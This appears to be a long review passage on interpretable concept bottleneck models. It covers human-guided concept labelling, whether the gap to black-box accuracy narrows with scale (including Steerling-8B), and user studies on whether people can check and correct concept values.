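The head can predict accurately even from a concept value that is always wrong. If the extractor reports blond hair exactly when the hair isn't blond, the head only needs a weight of the opposite sign to be as accurate as before, but every explanation that mentions blond hair will be false.

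### How far a few human labels help

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, test whether a small number of human labels can repair the values. Their system is called VH-CBM, for "vision-plus-human-guided". Its premise is that CLIP may answer badly when asked about one phrase in one photograph, but still give similar photographs similar embeddings. It works as follows:

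1. CLIP, or the newer vision model DINOv3, computes an embedding for every image.
2. People label 40 random images for every concept. They then add the equivalent of 60 more images in each of five rounds, which makes 340 in total.
3. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the value for any other image from the labelled images with nearby embeddings. It also gives a measure of its own uncertainty.
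4. A linear head learns to predict the class from these estimates, using all the training images.

The Gaussian process sets the covariance between two images at distance d in proportion to exp(−d²/2ρ²) and learns the length ρ from the data. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of ρ and 0.01 at 3ρ, so a labelled image affects the estimates for its close neighbours and hardly any others.

The Gaussian process's uncertainty helps reduce labelling work. On CelebA, each round starts with 95 random photographs, which have 3,705 concept values in total. People label only the 2,340 values that the Gaussian process is least sure of, the same number as in 60 fully labelled photographs.

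The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the concepts. The fourth dataset contains photographs of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Best of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 labelled images | VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | Ordinary bottleneck, every image labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
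| Birds | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

On the faces, labelling 340 photographs (1.4% of the training set) closes a little over half of the gap between the best published method and full human labelling. Partial labelling closes most of the gap on the drawn scenes and skin lesions. It helps least on the birds because VLG-CBM already scored 0.91 there. Label-free CBM scored 0.45 on the birds, so its values were no better than guesses.

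The skin lesion dataset is the closest to a medical use, and VLG-CBM scored exactly 0.50 on it. But the dataset's seven "concepts" are types of lesion, and the task is to say whether a lesion is malignant. These concepts are diagnoses, so only a specialist could check them.

Much of the improvement comes from the human labels, not the Gaussian process. An ordinary bottleneck trained on the same number of labelled faces scored 0.81, a point behind VH-CBM. VH-CBM had a larger lead when Debole and colleagues measured the concepts by F1 (0.69 against 0.60). With DINOv3's embeddings, a plain linear classifier for each concept did at least as well as VH-CBM on the faces and the skin lesions. A developer with a few hundred labelled images could reasonably try these linear classifiers first.

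The Gaussian process does give better-calibrated probabilities. When a well-calibrated model gives a concept a 70% probability for each of many images, about 70% of those images have it. VH-CBM's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on the four datasets, while even the bottlenecks trained on full human labels had errors above 0.3. A reader can therefore tell which of VH-CBM's values to doubt. LaBo's error was between 0.77 and 0.89, but its concept values are cosine similarities, which were not meant to be probabilities.

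The improvement is less complete on other measures. On the faces, VH-CBM with CLIP scored 0.40 for disentanglement, compared with 0.29 for Label-free CBM and 0.75 for full human labelling. The comparison does not cover leakage, which remains possible because the head receives decimals computed from an embedding.

Labelling 340 images is also slow. It takes 13,260 answers for the faces and 38,080 for the birds, or about 18 and 53 hours at five seconds per answer. Labelling all 25,000 training faces at that speed would take about 1,350 hours.

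More labels won't make up for a concept missing from the list, and its absence can affect the concepts that are listed. In experiments on language and vision tasks, Parisini and colleagues found that adding a missing concept reorganised how a bottleneck represented its existing concepts.

### Newer annotators

The annotators in the first study were weak by today's standards. CLIP dates from 2021, and LLaVA-Phi3 is small enough to run locally. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might label images better, but say that developers of bottlenecks seldom use them because they require so much computation. The results are therefore good evidence about LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM as published, but weak evidence about what the best current vision-language models could do.

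De Santis and colleagues, who use GPT-4.1 to label concepts for M-CBM, report better concept predictions than earlier bottlenecks achieve, which is some sign of progress. The results aren't directly comparable, because M-CBM's concepts don't come from a list that people have already labelled. A stronger annotator also wouldn't remove every problem. If the prompt reveals the bird's class, a stronger model can label more concepts from general facts about that class, without using the photograph.

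### Checking answers about text

For text, Ludan and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers matched human ones much more often for restaurant reviews than for fake news. This is probably because a complaint about cold food is enough to answer a question about food quality, while judging whether a news story's claims are credible requires facts from outside the story.

Even the 89% agreement on restaurant reviews is hard to judge without knowing how often two people agree with each other. Disagreements between "uncertain" and "not applicable" also don't affect the prediction, because both count as 0, but a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" changes the concept's value by two.

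Expert ratings of a question's relevance don't show whether the language model answers it correctly. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's questions highly were judging whether drug use, for example, matters for readmission. The language model could still attribute drug use to the patient when the note says that the patient's brother uses drugs.

Rare concepts are the hardest to check. If 5% of patients are homeless, a random sample of 200 patients' notes will include about ten from homeless patients. If the language model identifies nine of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A hospital that cares about such a concept would have to find more cases, and searching only the notes that the model marked "yes" would leave out the patients it failed to identify.

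## Does the gap to black boxes narrow as foundation models grow?

Better foundation models should repair some of these faults. A stronger vision-language model will probably detect fewer neckties that aren't there, and a concept bottleneck that relies on it should become more accurate. But a developer can also build a black box with the same foundation model, so the black box improves too. A rise in the readable model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the gap is narrowing unless someone also measures the new black box.

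The answer also depends on whether one measures the gap in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. In a hypothetical example, a black box gets 10% of cases wrong and a bottleneck gets 12% wrong, and a better encoder halves both figures. The gap shrinks from two percentage points to one, so choosing the more readable model now adds fewer mistakes. But the bottleneck still makes 20% more errors than the black box, because both models improved by the same proportion.

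Scale can mean three things here, and each calls for different evidence:

- **A stronger foundation model.** The bottleneck's errors would have to fall faster than those of a black box built on the same model.
- **More training examples.** The gap would have to shrink as both predictors learn from the same larger dataset.
- **More concepts.** Accuracy would have to rise by more than it does with the same number of meaningless phrases, and a person would still have to be able to read the result.

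### Stronger image encoders

Tapli and colleagues built bottlenecks on four image encoders and compared each with a linear probe on the same encoder, using ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each encoder, they tried four vision-language models as the source of the concept scores, and the table gives the best result. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Best bottleneck | Gap in points | Extra errors |
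|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 | 14% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 0.50 | 7% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 0.42 | 7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 | 12% |

With ResNet-50, the bottleneck misclassifies 9.88% of the photographs and the black-box probe 8.70%, so the bottleneck makes about 14% more errors. With Perception Encoder, the error rates are 3.86% and 3.44%, so it makes about 12% more. The gap in percentage points shrank by almost two thirds, but the relative gap fell and then rose again. From ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder, the best bottleneck's accuracy rose by 6.02 points and the probe's by 5.26, so most of the bottleneck's improvement also occurred in the black box.

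The result also depends on which vision-language model scores the concepts. With SAIL, the bottleneck made 66% more errors than the probe on ResNet-50 and 87% more on Perception Encoder. With FLAIR, it made 49% more on ResNet-50 and 79% more on Perception Encoder. In both cases, the gap in percentage points still shrank.

These differences are small and call for caution. ImageNet100 usually has 5,000 test photographs, so a difference of 0.42 points would be 21 photographs, and the comparison has no error bars. Taking the best of four bottlenecks also slightly favours the interpretable models. Tapli and colleagues appear to have trained these bottlenecks to imitate the probes in the table, since the ResNet-50 result with SAIL matches their distilled model. If so, a better black box directly produces a better bottleneck.

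A linear probe isn't the best available black box, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. A developer who doesn't need a readable model could retrain the whole encoder on the task or put a deeper network on top, so the gap to the best black box may be larger than these figures.

Tapli and colleagues also compare their best bottlenecks with the published results of older ones. On Places365 scenes, they report 54.6%, against 43.7% for Label-free CBM and 47.3% for a linear probe on ResNet-50. But the new bottleneck uses Perception Encoder, and the comparison includes no linear probe on that encoder, so the eleven-point rise over Label-free CBM doesn't show whether the gap to black boxes narrowed.

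Their 86.7% on the birds raises a similar problem. The main text attributes it to ResNet-18, but the appendix lists Perception Encoder. Perception Encoder seems more likely, because the black box reached only 76.7% with ResNet-18 in earlier studies.

On the full ImageNet, the system scored 81.6% with Perception Encoder, below the 84.0% that LaBo had reached with an older encoder. The small gaps on ImageNet100 may therefore not carry over to harder tasks.

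### More photographs per class

The clearest results on training set size are now dated. *Language in a Bottle* compares LaBo with a linear probe on eleven datasets, starting with one training image per class.

| Training images per class | LaBo | Linear probe | LaBo's errors compared with the probe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% | 24% fewer |
| 2 | 68.1% | 65.1% | 9% fewer |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% | 1% more |
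| 8 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 5% more |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% | 13% more |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% | 13% more |

More data helped the black box more than LaBo, until the relative gap levelled off at 16 images. LaBo's early lead comes partly from its starting weights. If GPT-3 wrote "white chest" about hens, LaBo gives that phrase a high weight for "hen" before training on any photographs. The probe has to learn hundreds of weights per class from scratch. LaBo lost much of its early lead when it started from random weights, and the starting weights mattered less as the number of photographs grew.

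The average covers large differences between datasets. With one image per class, LaBo scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and the probe scored 62.4%. On satellite images, LaBo led by six points with one image per class but trailed by five with four. On flowers, it trailed even with one image per class, at 82.1% against 88.1%. Some of its highest-weighted phrases for flowers were scientific names and plant families, which are not visible in a photograph.

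ImageNet is the most encouraging case for readable models. LaBo trailed the probe by 2.8 points with eight images per class and matched it when both used the full set. But LaBo used 50,000 phrases on ImageNet, enough to nearly reproduce the probe, and the experiments with random words make it doubtful that the meaning of the phrases closed the gap.

The one-image comparison also favors LaBo because a linear probe doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. CLIP scored 52.5% on the birds in Roth and colleagues' tests using the class names and no training images, though they may have used a different version of CLIP. LaBo's reported score with one photograph per species was 54.2%.

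*Language in a Bottle* includes one black box, CoOp, that uses the text encoder. CoOp learns what context to put around each class name. With 16 images per class on five datasets, LaBo and CoOp both averaged 70.1%, and the probe averaged 72.2%.

In 2026 results on readable rules, CLIPPER's advantage over an ordinary rule search also disappeared as the training data grew. A language model's general knowledge seems to compensate for missing examples, and it helps less once those examples are available.

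### More concepts per class

LaBo also became more accurate with longer lists. These are its averages over the eleven datasets with all the training images, where the probe scored 87.4%:

| Phrases per class | LaBo | Gap to the probe, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 83.8% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 2.7 |
| 25 | 85.3% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 85.7% | 1.7 |

Increasing the number of phrases from one to five closed more than half of the gap. Going from 25 to 50 raised accuracy by less than half a point. A longer list helped much more when there was only one training image per class, with accuracy rising from 41.9% with one phrase to 63.0% with 50.

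Even a short list of five phrases per species comes to 1,000 phrases for 200 bird species. *Language in a Bottle* doesn't test random phrases at matching list lengths, but in Yan and colleagues' bird experiment, random words performed as well as GPT-3's phrases once the list was long enough. So part of the gain from a longer list probably comes from recovering more of the embedding, which a linear probe already uses in full.

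### A larger language model to write the phrases

A better encoder improves both the bottleneck and the probe. The probe doesn't use the phrases that the language model writes, so any gain from a larger language model helps only the bottleneck and narrows the gap.

*Language in a Bottle* tests this on ImageNet with four versions of GPT-3 and everything else unchanged. The parameter counts are the paper's own.

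| Phrases written by | 1 image per class | 2 images | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, 175 billion parameters | 51.1% | 57.4% | 62.9% | 72.6% | 84.0% |
| Curie, 13 billion | 45.8% | 53.9% | 60.4% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Babbage, 6.7 billion | 44.6% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 71.7% | 83.9% |
| Ada, 2.7 billion | 43.1% | 53.3% | 61.0% | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| Linear probe, no phrases | 42.3% | 55.7% | 64.8% | 75.1% | 83.9% |

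With one image per class, using the largest version instead of the smallest added eight points. The largest has about 65 times as many parameters, or six doublings, so each doubling added about 1.3 points on average. The same change added 0.2 points with 16 images per class and nothing with all the images. Two images per class was the only setting where size determined whether the method beat the probe.

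All four versions are old and weak by current standards. But the flat results with plenty of data don't suggest that phrases from a newer model would improve accuracy much in that setting. With phrases from a model that was small even in 2022, accuracy was already close to the probe's.

On tables, the language model's strength seems to matter little as well, judging by CLIPPER's similar results with different models.

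The foundation model's size probably matters more when the model also labels the concepts in the training photographs, since accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply when De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5. But those two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy changes with size.

For text, the language model that answers the questions can also predict the label directly, as GPT-4 did in Ludan and colleagues' tests. A stronger model might answer every question better but also predict labels better directly, leaving the gap between the interpretable predictor and the black box unchanged. To measure how the gap changes with model size, researchers would have to keep the questions fixed, have models of several sizes answer them, and compare each resulting predictor with a black box built on the same model.

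### A language model with named concepts inside

A more ambitious approach is to train a large model with readable parts from the beginning. In February 2026, Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released one such language model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available model that is interpretable by design. In the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present their own measurements of Steerling.

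Most language models produce one token at a time. Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, but its last step is the usual one. The network computes a list of numbers h for each position, and an output layer takes the dot product of h with a vector W for every token in the vocabulary to get that token's score. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept module before the output layer, which splits h into three parts:

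h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own during training, and ε is the residual. A token's score splits exactly into k·W + u·W + ε·W, and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

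An automated system, Atlas, labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with the named concepts. The model learns to predict those labels while it learns to predict the text.

Steerling isn't a strict concept bottleneck, because the residual ε lets information bypass the concepts. Since ε is defined as h minus the other two parts, the output layer always receives exactly h, however poor the concepts are. Training randomly drops parts of ε to reduce the model's reliance on it, but a small loss of accuracy is still less surprising than if the model had to work from named concepts alone.

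### What Steerling gives up

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks, taking the other models' scores from published reports. The second column below leaves out one of the seven, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
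| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling scores about six points below the average of the six, and almost 16 points below OLMo 2. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of the mathematics problems. Its mathematics score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in a late stage of training that added more mathematics and code, so its lead over those two models probably comes from the choice of training data.

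Madsen and colleagues describe the result as competitive, since the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a fair point, but because the models differ in computation, data, training methods and length of training, nobody can tell from this table how much the concepts reduce performance. Steerling also lost general knowledge in the second half of its first training run, which the researchers trace to masking too much of the text. A direct comparison would require a second eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the concept module.

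They did make that comparison with smaller models, training ordinary and diffusion language models with and without the module. They then fitted a power law relating loss to training computation. (The loss is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the right tokens.) For ordinary language models, ten times the computation cut the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%.

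The readable models appear to catch up as they grow, partly because their concept module takes up a shrinking share of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues point out that the list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling. The smallest readable models do badly because most of their parameters are used for concepts, which makes the curve look steeper than it would otherwise. The narrowing may be real over this range, but it can't continue once the module is a negligible share of the model.

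The range of computation is also narrow. The paper describes it as three orders of magnitude, but the largest budget listed for small models without concepts is only 17 times the smallest. Steerling used about 760 times that largest budget. The most accurate curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the measured loss was 2.72, so the readable model did somewhat worse than expected from the results of smaller related models.

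### Whether the readable part grows too

Madsen and colleagues make a second claim, that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows. One of their measures is the share of a token's score that comes from the concept module:

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

Steerling's average of 87.6% pools named and unnamed concepts. In an invented example, if named concepts contributed 1 point to a token's score, unnamed concepts 7 and the residual 1, the measure would be 89%, but named concepts would account for only a ninth of the total. A model could therefore improve on this measure without any increase in the part a person can read.

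In another measure, more closely tied to names, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most. This rating rose with computation across the small models. In Steerling's first training run, however, it peaked near 4 in the first third and then slipped to 3.73. It recovered slightly to 3.77 in the later stage.

The residual is harder to remove than one would expect from the 87.6%. When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without it, the score on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a passage, and guessing gives 25%. They kept the residual because of this loss and because they didn't know how it would grow with model size.

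Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more favourable result, with only a small effect on several benchmarks when the residual was removed from the finished model. The two tests differ because Steerling was trained with the residual in place and with parts of it sometimes missing. In both tests, though, the model kept its unnamed concepts. Measuring the accuracy of a readable language model would require removing those as well as the residual.

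## Do readable concepts help people judge and correct predictions?

Defenders of machine-made concepts argue that people can check and correct them, while critics worry that familiar names will make incorrect values look trustworthy. Most experiments on correction can't show which side is right, because they follow Koh and colleagues and use the dataset's labels as the corrections, so nobody has to notice a mistake first.

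### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items and got no feedback.

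The researchers assigned each person to one of four kinds of support. One group worked alone, a second saw only the model's predicted label, and a third saw the label along with six concepts, each marked as detected or not. The fourth group saw the same information and could also click a concept to switch it on or off, after which a linear head recomputed the prediction. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The model was right on eight of each person's ten items.

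| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three didn't differ significantly from one another. On the birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while the label-only group did not. Adding concepts to the label raised scores by three or four points, but that gain wasn't significant. The overall figures therefore show that people benefit from a model like this, but not that concepts make it more useful than the label alone. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

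The concepts might still help people catch the model's mistakes. On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only the model's label were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, about as often as people working unaided. The difference between 55% and 68% just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). With editable concepts, the improvement was smaller and not significant.

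On the bird images, by contrast, there was no sign that seeing the concepts helped people resist a wrong prediction. Judging by the published averages, people working alone were right on about 69% of the images that the model got wrong, compared with about 55% with the label and about 50% with fixed concepts. These drops weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### The people who edited

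About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the birds). The rest mostly edited sensibly. Across the whole group, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones on the birds. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones.

Leaving out the people who never edited raises the group's accuracy on the birds from 83% to 86%. The difference from the label-only group's 79% is then just statistically significant (p = 0.049). But people chose whether to edit, so those who did may have been more careful from the start, and the label-only group still includes its careless members.

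Bogani and colleagues think self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails. That argument isn't decisive, since being careful may help more when the evidence is visible in a photograph. A comparison of individual answers provides better evidence. Among people who edited at least once, the odds of a correct answer were almost three times as high on images where they edited a concept as on images where they didn't. But this difference could also arise if people edited mainly when the markings were easy to see. An experiment that required a random half of the participants to check every concept would provide clearer evidence.

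Editing didn't help on the emails, where people were right 82% of the time when they edited and 83% when they didn't. This may be because the email concepts are vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the emails independently, they agreed on 74% of the concept values, compared with 90% for the birds. A person who switches off "operational tone" may just have a different opinion of the email, and then the new value is no better than the old one.

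On the birds, people who edited also gave the model a lower median rating for whether it could do better than a novice (4 out of 7, against 5 in the label-only group). Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Where the six concepts came from

In both experiments, the researchers chose the six concepts by hand from the features already listed in each dataset, so neither experiment tests a list of concepts written by a language model. They also kept only bird photographs in which every relevant body part was visible. Both choices make the concepts easier to check than those in a typical machine-made list.

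The concept labels used for training came only partly from people. Language models labelled the emails, guided by expert annotations of some of them. The bird labels were the usual ones, which give every photograph of a species the same values.

The researchers also renamed some concepts to make them clearer, and at least one new name seems to have changed the meaning. The value shown as "crested head" came from a detector trained on the label "brown crown", while the instructions told people to look for a small tuft of raised feathers. A bird can have a brown crown without a crest, so someone who followed the instructions could "correct" a value that was accurate for crown colour.

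Another weakness of the bird experiment is that the researchers excluded 209 of its 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 worked without support and only 9 had editable concepts. The remaining groups may therefore differ in attentiveness as well as in the help they received. However, the results also held among the first 400 recruits, whom the researchers assigned entirely at random.

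### Robots whose rules are known

It is hard to find out why a correction fails on real data, because nobody knows the exact rule that links the concepts to the label. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring What Matters* by generating artificial tasks from rules they write themselves.

In their main task, a model sorts drawings of robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The 7,680 robots differ in nine features, such as head shape and whether they have knees. A formula determines each robot's type from several of these features. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, but the training images include only six of the ten. This imitates a real project, where the people who list the concepts have seen only some of the cases.

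The researchers compared five lists of concepts:

- the true concepts used in the formula,
- "discovered" concepts, which annotators would list after seeing the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes,
- the discovered concepts with CLIP supplying the labels,
- concepts written by a language model, and
- single words ranked by CLIP.

They also simulated three correctors: a perfect one that always gives the true value, an "expert" that is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that answers from the image. The table gives the accuracy of a standard bottleneck (Label-free CBM for the three automated lists) before correction and after each corrector has supplied values for every concept where the bottleneck's prediction was uncertain.

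| Concepts | No correction | Perfect corrector | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

A black-box network reached 88% accuracy. With the true concepts and a perfect corrector, the bottleneck model beat it by about four percentage points. With the discovered concepts, the bottleneck model was less accurate than the black box even after every correction, because 40% of the test robots had foot shapes that weren't on the list. For those robots, the corrector could only mark all six listed shapes as absent, which gives the head no information about whether the feet are pointed. The fully corrected model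 was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the others.

Correcting more concepts isn't always better. With the true concepts, the simulated expert raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but to only 86.0% by correcting all the uncertain ones. A person who is right 80% of the time improves on a model's guess but adds errors when overruling a detector that is right 95% of the time, so it matters which concepts a system asks people to check.

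Most worryingly, even perfect corrections made the model worse with all three automated lists. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by about as much as before, even though the rounding changed no answers. The head had been relying on the decimals, like the leaky model that Parisini and colleagues tested on 3D shapes. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets. They also tested three more elaborate kinds of bottleneck on the robots. With the automated lists, correction improved none of them, although one lost almost no accuracy.

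This is strong evidence against letting people overwrite values in this kind of image classifier without further training. It probably applies less to a bottleneck whose head has only received yes-or-no answers, because those answers have no decimals for a correction to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss, which penalises wrong predictions after correction, is another possible remedy, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

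The language model was a poor corrector for a different reason. On the true and discovered concepts, it and the simulated expert each answered about 80% of the questions correctly. But the expert recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, and the language model only 11%. The model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, which was also the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the benefits swapped too. A corrector's average accuracy on concepts is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

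A change to the head can also make corrections less useful. Robots of both types have knees, so a developer might reasonably forbid the model from counting knees as evidence against a type. That constraint removes the concept from the formula and makes the uncorrected model more accurate, since its detector could only guess about knees. But correcting every concept then raises accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint.

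### Checking a few concepts to save work

In the other benchmark, a model checks whether completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits are valid. The 27 concepts are whether each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains each digit once, and a board is valid if all 27 are true. The model decides only when it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time, and passes the remaining boards to a person.

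The standard bottleneck could decide 80% of clearly drawn boards without help, while the black box could decide only 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the black box does poorly because it has to learn the whole rule at once. When a person checked up to three concepts on each undecided board, the bottleneck's share rose to 84%. Checking all 27 raised it to 88.5%, but the extra checks took more work than they saved.

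Those gains are small compared with the variation between runs. With blurrier images, each detector became only slightly less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. On these images, the bottleneck could decide 59% of boards alone and 71% after up to three checks. The benefit probably depends on the task being a list of requirements that must all be met, as in checking whether a form is complete, and few diagnoses work that way.

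### How many concepts a person can handle

Bogani and colleagues used six concepts partly because of an earlier experiment by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. In that experiment, 125 online workers looked at photographs of scenes and said which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. The workers then guessed which of four classes a model had predicted, using a score computed from their answers. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

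| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts, but predicted the output no better. Even eight concepts gave only a small advantage over examples, and the examples took less time.

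When asked to weigh an explanation's simplicity against how often it matched the model, 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. This limit is a rough guide because it depends on the options they offered, and recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts. A developer who needs to find a fault in a model may accept a longer list than an online worker would.

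Machine-made concept lists for images are far longer than the list of 32 that people checked at about 1.4 seconds per concept. At that pace, checking one photograph would take five minutes with Label-free CBM's 211 bird concepts, 48 minutes with LaBo's 2,000, and 20 hours with LaBo's 50,000 concepts for ImageNet.

If the head uses only a few concepts per class, a person can check those instead of the whole list. VLG-CBM uses five on average, which is well within the limit, while Label-free CBM uses 25 to 35, which is close to the limit or over it. But checking only the predicted species' concepts isn't always enough. If the model missed a marking that would have favoured a similar species, the mistake may appear only in that other species' list. A person comparing three species under Label-free CBM might have to check around 90 entries, minus any that the lists share.

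Methods that ask a language model questions are easier to check. BC-LLM uses 4 to 10 questions, and a Text Bottleneck Model uses at most 30. But checking an answer against a long discharge note takes longer than checking one against a picture of a bird, so the practical limit for documents may well be lower than 32 questions.

### Tests with professionals

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin photographs each. Their model used 22 concepts that dermatologists had chosen, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the photographs. Participants could move a slider to change any concept's value.

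Seven of the 12 participants made a total of 93 concept changes, 14 of which altered the predicted diagnosis. About half the changes looked like clear corrections. In the others, participants chose an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly, which suggests that they were unsure or exploring how the model would respond. In a companion experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice, and only 23 of the 52 who could edit its concepts did so.

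Furby and colleagues conclude that concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy. They also found that people's trust was sometimes misplaced. Closer agreement isn't necessarily good when the model gets three photographs in ten wrong. As Bogani and colleagues point out, every dermatologist had editable concepts, so we can't tell from the experiment what they would have done with only a label or no help. Participants also had no readable formula to consult, because the head was a small neural network.

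Editing concept values may work better when users know the correct values themselves. Readers know which topics interest them, but a doctor may be as unsure as the model about a mark on the skin. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender that combined users' own concepts with automatically generated ones. Letting people edit the concept values improved its recommendations by 20% to 47%.

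Professionals have worked much less with machine-made concepts. The clinicians in BC-LLM's hospital experiment rated whether its questions were relevant, but they didn't use the answers to make decisions. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a bottleneck that uses concepts derived by a language model to diagnose a severe form of lung failure. Its developers checked three of them (pneumonia, pancreatitis and cardiac failure) against expert labels and called full validation infeasible. A doctor on a busy ward has less time than a research team, and so is also unlikely to check every concept.

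Nobody seems to have published a trial in which clinicians make decisions with machine-made concepts and a control group sees only the predicted label. Such a trial would need independently checked concept values, to show whether the clinicians' edits were right, and a record of the time they spent. It would also have to be fairly large, since Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 340 people, each judging ten items, to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. Few hospitals could spare that many specialists, although a smaller number could each judge more cases.
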